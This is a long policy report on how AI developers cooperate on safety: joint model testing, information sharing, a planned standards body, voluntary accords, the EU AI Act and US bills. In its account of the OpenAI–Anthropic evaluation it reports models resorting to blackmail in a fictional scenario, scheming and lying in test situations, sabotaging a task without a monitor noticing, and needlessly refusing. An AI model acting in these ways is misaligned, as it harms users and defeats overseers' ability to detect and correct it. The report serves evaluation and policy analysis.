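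The usual remedy for outdated standards is regular revision. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which the criteria for coverage would be reviewed at least once a year and would eventually depend on what a model can do instead of how much computing power went into training it. Revision works well enough if an agency can change the rules. If every party has to consent to each change, revision is as difficult as the original negotiation, and an outdated clause could survive because one developer likes it. A standard that requires developers to admit evaluators and report incidents will probably stay useful longer than one that prescribes a particular test.

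### Do common standards favor incumbents?

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic voluntarily accepts a burden that becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors less able to bear it. Requiring a certificate for models with a certain capability might also freeze the ranking of companies at the time the rule took effect.

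Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, but the developers best placed to challenge the leaders would be covered and could face high compliance costs. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, or 40% of the annual revenue of a company just over the $500 million threshold, although a smaller company would presumably need a smaller contract.

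The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Bank examiners work for the supervisor, but embedded evaluators are under contract to the company they examine, and The New Indian Express notes that the company keeps a narrow power to redact. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and therefore doubts that the industry should police itself. His criticism weakens the case for standards that the leading companies write and enforce themselves. A government could answer much of it by choosing the evaluators and charging developers according to their size. The industry could still capture the regulator, though the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March 2026 suggests that the company hasn't yet captured the government.

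### Agreement without China

Amodei concedes much of the objection about China. He argues, as Bauschard recounts in *The Race to What?* (2026), that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so American companies acting alone could not safely gain that much time.

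He would widen the lead with controls on chip exports, better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorized distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. Bauschard replies that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead is meant to prevent. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, also casts doubt on this approach. It models a race between two players, including a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its chips are restricted. If the model is right, showing China the evidence from incidents like the Hugging Face attack would do more to bring about an agreement than export controls would.

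The first political reactions were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. A common standard would still reduce risk without China, but by less. If two of the six developers were Chinese and only the other four halved their risk, the total risk would fall from 11.4% to 7.7%, as long as the Chinese developers didn't take more risks in response. Safety requirements that cause little delay are therefore worth adopting without China, but a long delay is much harder to defend.

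Bringing China in would also require a way to check what it does. Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped numbers of missiles, which satellites could count. Satellites can't measure how fast AI is improving itself, and from outside, a data center where a model is training its successor looks like one where a model is answering users' questions. The parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 faced a similar problem and left out underground nuclear tests because these couldn't be detected from a distance.

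## What joint testing and information sharing have delivered

Unlike common standards, narrow cooperation already has a track record. Developers have tested each other's models, warned each other about threats and given rivals early use of a dangerous tool. This is fairly clear evidence that competing companies can cooperate in these ways, but there is less evidence that doing so changed any of their decisions.

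### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models are long out of date, so their scores matter now only as evidence of what such an exercise can find.

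OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests through the public API, which software developers use to build on a model. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its own models that would have interfered with the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves and not products such as ChatGPT, which could have extra protection. Access wasn't quite equal, because OpenAI could read and quote Claude's step-by-step reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out any test that depended on a model's private reasoning.

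Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it was not compatible with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. GPT-5, OpenAI's next major release, came out too late to be included.

Most of the tests measured what the models would try to do, not what they could achieve. In Anthropic's largest test, an AI agent built on Claude played the user in long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored them, usually with no indication of which model was being tested. Each score averages about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI tested for scheming with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. They ran 13 artificial situations 100 times each. Each situation gave the models an incentive to misbehave and then lie about it.

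| Test | Run by | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping simulated users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 | The instructions given to the models encouraged it |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic modified the scenario for these two models |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The conversations were extreme edge cases |
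| Factual questions without web search | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% | With search, all the models do very well |
| Guarding a hidden password | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores | The test was too easy to separate them |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall | OpenAI built most scenarios to trip up its own smaller models |

Anthropic's most worrying results concerned misuse. When a simulated user claimed to be working on a government security assessment, GPT-4.1 explained how to weaponize anthrax. All the models, including Anthropic's own, sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. But Anthropic also judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as the Claude models overall, a finding that is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest.

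OpenAI's results on factual questions show why a single safety score can mislead. In a test about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements, largely because they often declined to answer. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. Which model is safer depends on whether the user prefers no answer to the risk of a wrong one, and two companies could disagree about that even with the same data.

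It is hard to identify anything either company changed because of the exercise. OpenAI points to GPT-5's improvements on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), hallucination and misuse. But it launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing, and says the problems Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. Bowman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy, again without crediting OpenAI's tests. The clearer benefit was to the tests themselves. OpenAI valued scenarios it hadn't concentrated on, such as those about whistleblowing, and Anthropic found ways to improve its tools. No release depended on the outcome, since all six models were already public.

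OpenAI hoped the exercise would help show how to evaluate safety across the industry, but neither company appears to have published a second round in 2026. Bowman and colleagues had expected such exercises to stay "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", because they take a lot of organizing and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought openly releasing test materials would scale better. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists one such release from after the exercise, an open-source tool called Petri that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models.

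If Anthropic is right, developers can get much of the benefit of joint testing without any agreement. A company that publishes a test doesn't need to trust its rivals or ask its lawyers what it may tell them. But an outsider using a published test such as Petri still needs a company's consent to switch off its filters or examine a model before release.

### Agreeing on how to test

The two companies deliberately avoided precise comparisons, which the test setup could have made misleading. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software it had built for Claude, which passed commands to tools as plain text instead of through OpenAI's own tool interface. This is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations.

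A sabotage test had a similar problem. While completing a harmless task, models also had to complete a harmful one without a monitor noticing it. The Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, which would make them look much more dangerous. But Anthropic's software didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which particularly handicapped o3 and o4-mini. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how capable the models were under these conditions. If the companies had agreed beforehand to treat the higher score as a warning sign, they might have been responding mainly to the software.

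Testers also tend to write tests around the models they know. OpenAI's staff had found sequences of prompts that might make particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and they tried the same prompts on Claude. Claude did very well, which might mean it was more robust, or only that nobody had searched as hard for its weak points.

Testing models under the same conditions can distort the results. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model acts as a math tutor and has to guide a student without giving away the answer, whatever the student says. OpenAI's models accept a separate message from the software developer for rules like this. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the message out of the comparison, and OpenAI's models did worse than they would have in a real product.

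Automated graders make further mistakes. In a test of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), OpenAI asked the models 60 questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the difference came from grading errors. The grader often recognized a blunt refusal but marked a model down for politely steering the user towards something legal.

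Governments have met the same difficulty. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot for a new international network of such institutes. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the results. When the network turned to AI agents in July 2025, it focused more on testing methods than on the models' scores. It was sensible to work on methods first, but as a result these exercises provide little evidence about which models are dangerous.

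The American and British institutes avoided much of this problem when they tested OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. They didn't need to make every score comparable, because each could look for different problems. OpenAI also had less to lose by showing an unreleased model to government institutes than to a competitor.

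Choosing a shared test method appeared earlier in this report to be a coordination problem, in which each developer wants to do what the other does. These cases fit that description, since there is no sign that anyone cheated or withdrew. The payoff table leaves out the work of specifying the method. Two developers that agree to use the same questions must also agree on the software around the model, the number of attempts, the grader and how to treat features that only one model has. OpenAI found the exercise fairly straightforward to run, but thought that more standardization would make another one easier and that independent evaluators are particularly useful in this area.

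### The Frontier Model Forum and distillation

Sharing information takes less work than joint testing and can be continuous. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members share this information largely in private, so outsiders can't tell how often they do it or whether a warning has ever led a member to fix something.

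Distillation offers a rare look at the limits of this sharing. Chris Meserole, the Forum's head, testified in 2026 that members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. Press reports in April 2026 described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as cooperating against it. Both accounts can be true if the companies helped each other recognize suspicious use and each decided alone how to respond. They would conflict if the companies had also agreed on a joint response, such as all cutting off the same customer.

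Pooling warning signs can help even if developers do not coordinate their response. Suppose a company that wants to copy the leading models opens 30 accounts with each of three developers, and each developer investigates when it finds 50 linked accounts. Separately, none would notice. If they compare the payment details or network addresses behind the accounts, they find 90 linked accounts, and each can close its own 30. Developers therefore need cooperation most for identifying such accounts. Jointly refusing a customer is also legally riskier than sharing a list of warning signs. How much companies may safely share is disputed, though, and some bills would protect such sharing.

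Distillation is partly a safety concern, because a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But each of these companies also loses money when someone copies its model, so they would have good reason to cooperate against distillation even if AI posed no danger. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that rivals will work together on safety in general. Stronger evidence would be a member warning the others about a flaw that made its own product look bad, but there is no public record of that.

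### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also share access to a model, which is more useful than a warning. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, including Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

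Glasswing was unusual for a cooperative project because its partners had little to agree on. Anthropic alone decided to restrict the model and chose who could use it. Google didn't have to delay a product, reveal a model or accept a danger threshold. The project therefore avoided most of the problems that make agreements fail, but it restrained only Anthropic, and other developers could still release a model with the same abilities.

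The benefit depends on how quickly the partners fix the vulnerabilities that models find and how long the head start lasts. Based on Mozilla's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the leading ones, the head start may last only about four months. Small organizations outside the project may run the same kinds of software with fewer people to maintain it. Restricted access also gives a private company considerable power over who gets protection first, including power over its competitors.

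A second case, from December 2026, involved encryption. Anthropic had announced that its models had found a new theoretical way to solve some of the mathematical problems that encryption depends on, though not one yet usable in a practical attack. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that, a few days later, the National Security Agency said leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. It also reports that eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, issued a joint statement supporting the government's advice to move to encryption that can also withstand quantum computers.

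The companies acted quickly and kept the dangerous details to a small group. Cloudflare's chief executive said that his company had received a briefing but couldn't yet share everything. This is roughly what supporters of narrow cooperation have in mind, but it was about the easiest case for cooperation, because the discoveries threatened everyone, including the companies' own businesses, and the remedy didn't require any of them to slow down. Many organizations still have to replace their encryption, which is most of the work, and it is too early to know how many will do it.

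### When developers share a tester

Developers that use the same outside tester get comparable scores, but they may also share its mistakes. Meta and Google both reported incidents in 2026 in tests they ran with Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. The incidents show how a single supplier can become a common point of failure. They don't establish that Irregular was at fault or that the incidents had the same cause, because a contractor that works for many of the leading developers will probably be connected to many of their incidents.

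If two testers each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model and they work independently, both will miss it 4% of the time. If they use the same method and always fail on the same models, both will miss it 20% of the time, so the second test catches nothing the first missed and creates false confidence.

The same reasoning applies to accidents during testing. If six developers use separate testers, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault in its setup, there is a 47% chance that at least one developer is affected. If all six share one such tester, that chance falls to 10%, but a fault would affect all six. The expected number of affected developers is 0.6 in both cases. Sharing a tester therefore needn't cause more accidents, but it can make them happen at the same time, when they are harder to contain.

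A single shared method would make scores comparable, but much of the value of the 2025 exercise came from the two companies testing differently. Bowman and colleagues note that there are more ways to design a test scenario than any single team could explore. Even within Anthropic's own work, o3 looked better than the Claude 4 models on many measures when one auditing agent examined it and no better when another did. A reasonable compromise would be a small common test for comparison, with each tester free to add its own, much as the American and British institutes did with o1.

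### The planned standards body

In September 2026 it emerged that three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were working on a larger project, an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had been discussing it before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) dates the first of several working-group meetings to July. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

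The companies had first wanted the government to have a role. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

They chose the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would have four main tasks:

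- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- settle how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

None of these tasks requires developers to slow down. But SAFA would be much broader than a joint test, because it would cover many risks and have no end date. It would turn methods that developers now choose for themselves into a common standard.

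As of late September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members thought it lacked the resources to keep up. The group had discussed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and possible scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes of the testing organization METR, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

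Membership was unsettled too. 李 reports that the planners didn't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers would have little say in its rules. If only three of the leading developers take part, SAFA will also have the limits of any partial agreement.

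*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planners modeled the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. But FINRA's authority rests on law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine them or bar them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. A purely voluntary SAFA would have none of that power. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, and the threat of leaving might soften the ruling in advance. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

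These events only modestly support Hubinger's theory that small successes lead to larger ones. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models about a year before the talks began, which may have made the talks easier. But the working group started meeting in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, and the White House later pressed the companies to reach an agreement. Fear of another incident and government pressure explain the timing at least as well as trust from a joint test.

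The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the end of 2026 or early 2027 as SAFA's hoped-for launch date. SAFA appears not to have launched publicly by early December. Reuters reports that by then the three companies and the other signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Unless SAFA starts work very soon, the three companies will have to choose their first auditors before it can accredit any.

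## What industry-wide and international commitments have delivered

Since 2023, companies and governments have made several broad agreements on AI safety, ranging from a dialogue between two countries to a law covering every developer that offers a model in Europe. Their record suggests that getting many parties to sign is fairly easy, but that it is much harder to get a promise that still constrains them when it becomes burdensome.

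### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose it.

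More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. No leading developer announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

The 2023 pause letter was only a request, so nobody broke a promise by ignoring it, and most of its signatories had no frontier model to stop training. The signatories of the July 2026 staff statement were much better placed, but they asked only for the tools to slow down. A pause is also the most demanding form of cooperation. Its failure in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether developers would accept milder standards.

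### Scoring the promises of 2023

Seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on safety.

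*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

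The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies did well where a promise cost them little. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk that the commitments named. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible, since none of the other five companies scored above two thirds.)

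A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security, so the real figure for model weights is probably higher than 17%. Other scores look too generous. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a government consortium, whether or not anyone shared information about risks there. Companies that made no images or sound could get full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound.

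The study also can't show how much the commitments changed. OpenAI might have scored 83% without promising anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories did better because their existing business practices already fitted the commitments. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring what the companies did or for telling the public about it, which they identify as an easily avoidable design flaw. Companies also faced no penalty for doing nothing.

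### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained safety promises from a more international group. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. More companies had joined by February 2025. No other safety agreement between developers has brought American and Chinese companies together in this way.

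On paper, these Frontier AI Safety Commitments are also quite strict. Each company has to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models and the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot mitigate its risks. In the pathogen example, developer B would have to stop if its model could help a novice and no safeguard reliably prevented this.

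But B sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Nobody else has the authority to check, and the only penalty for a breach is damage to B's reputation. There was already some reason to doubt that this penalty would be enough. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access improved later, as the joint American and British tests of OpenAI's o1 show.

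Many companies did publish the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so the companies could have improved a lot by learning from one another. Almost none of them set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capability at which they would pause development, although the Seoul promise to stop depends on these details.

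### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had made a clearer promise than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

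This is the position of the sole cooperator in the collective-action table, who gets the worst payoff. The argument may well be correct, but every developer in a close race can make it, including one that only wants to keep selling. A pledge that applies only while a company has a comfortable lead also stops applying when competition is fiercest and the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for close competition between developers. It later replaced its policy with one that relies more on publishing its safety plans and regular risk reports. The new policy seems hard to reconcile with the commitments, but no outside body could rule on whether it broke them.

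Anthropic still slowed down after the change in the text, with a six-week delay. In that respect it did more than its written obligation required. But a rival deciding whether to slow down as well needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and a promise that Anthropic can rewrite gives little assurance.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four layers of control:

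1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who has to do what inside each company. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until they do, each can choose its own auditor and criteria, so two clean audits may mean quite different things. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds, so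 a study like Wang and colleagues' would have trouble scoring compliance.

The accord is voluntary, and the government has no penalty for companies that ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories left room for legal requirements, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). It is too early to judge compliance because the signatories have until 31 December to hire auditors.

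On 25 September, Washington announced a separate channel between the American and Chinese governments for discussing AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help if, for example, an escaped AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and the victims mistook this for a deliberate attack. But the two governments have promised only to talk, and the dialogue sets no rules for developers in either country, so an inspector would have nothing to check.

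### The European Union's binding law

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 it has required developers to document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

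A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way of meeting these duties. Its safety chapter covers four risks in particular: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI, as Musk's company was then called, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

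Refusing to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gained Meta less than refusing to sign the Seoul commitments would have, because the EU AI Act still applies to it. Companies that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

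These powers were only four months old in early December, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Act shows that a legislature can impose broad safety duties on rival developers, including one that objects. How much safer their models become will depend on how firmly the Commission enforces those duties.

### Weak because broad, or weak because voluntary?

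Hubinger's advice to start with small wins might suggest that these commitments are weak because they try to cover too many companies and risks. They could also be weak because nobody has to keep them. Most of the broad commitments are voluntary, so the two explanations are hard to separate, but the table has two useful exceptions.

| Arrangement | Breadth | Strength of obligation | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
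|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Meant for all developers | A request | Nobody | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, many risks | Voluntary, often vague | Nobody | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, from several regions | Voluntary, with thresholds each company sets | Each company | Reputation |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | One company, severe risks | Voluntary, and the company can rewrite it | Mostly the company | Reputation |
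| White House Accord, 2026 | Six American companies, several risks | Voluntary | An auditor each company chooses | Reputation |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Two governments | A promise to talk | Nobody | None |
| EU AI Act and its code | Every developer on the EU market, many risks | Law, with a voluntary code | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The EU's law and Anthropic's policy suggest that lack of compulsion weakens these arrangements more than breadth does. The EU's law is broad, yet it has by far the strongest obligations. Anthropic's policy involves only one company, and its central pledge still gave way to competition.

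Two exceptions can't settle the question, and Europe is an unusual case. Most of the companies the Act burdens are American, so European legislators had fewer domestic developers to protect than Congress would have. Europe's market is also large enough that foreign developers would rather comply than leave. If a smaller country passed the same law, companies might stop offering their models there.

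Breadth still does some harm to voluntary agreements because each company has to consent, which gives the drafters a reason to weaken the text until the least willing company they want to include will sign. A legislature needs only a majority and can bind the companies that refuse, so the earlier calculation, in which 15 developers each had to accept ten clauses, describes a voluntary agreement well but says little about a law.

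The 2023 commitments show another drawback of breadth. The first seven signatories averaged 69% in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Adding those eight and Apple lowered the overall average to 53%, even if no company behaved any worse. Part of the problem was that one text had to fit very different businesses. Some of the later signatories largely didn't develop models, yet they still committed to protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for different kinds of company. The AI Act does something similar by imposing its heaviest duties only on the most capable models.

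Making safety commitments legally binding isn't enough on its own either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines if they don't. But the developers write the frameworks themselves, so a company can comply by keeping a weak promise. A strong obligation also requires someone other than the company to set its terms.

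Binding law takes a long time to put in place. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. The six companies signed the White House Accord within three weeks of Amodei's call to slow down. This difference in speed favors Amodei's approach of starting with voluntary standards while legislators work.

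### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress hasn't yet passed such a law for the United States. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill has three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one below:

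- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an annual independent audit.
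- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

The bill would avoid California's problem by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Its standard for the verifiers is less precise. They would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

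A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. The order would be narrower than Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because suspending one developer's model wouldn't by itself stop another developer from working on a similar one.

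Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day each, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, or about $110 million a day, the larger fine is only about 9% of that. Such a company might rather pay than withdraw its main product. The threat of prosecution for willful violations would probably deter its executives more.

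The bill's prospects depend partly on what happens to state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, giving companies a single national rule in return for audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline of a revised version on 19 November that would leave stricter state laws in place. Either version would create a common minimum standard, but the revised one gives the industry less reason to support it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revised version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors.

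The American AI Security Act, introduced by other members of Congress on 10 November, would instead give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. MeriTalk contrasts the bill with Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which developers may choose to give the government early access.

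Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill would apparently not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced it, because the attack began inside a test and the model was unreleased.

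The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The law would require a pause similar to the one the 2023 letter requested, but with no fixed end date.

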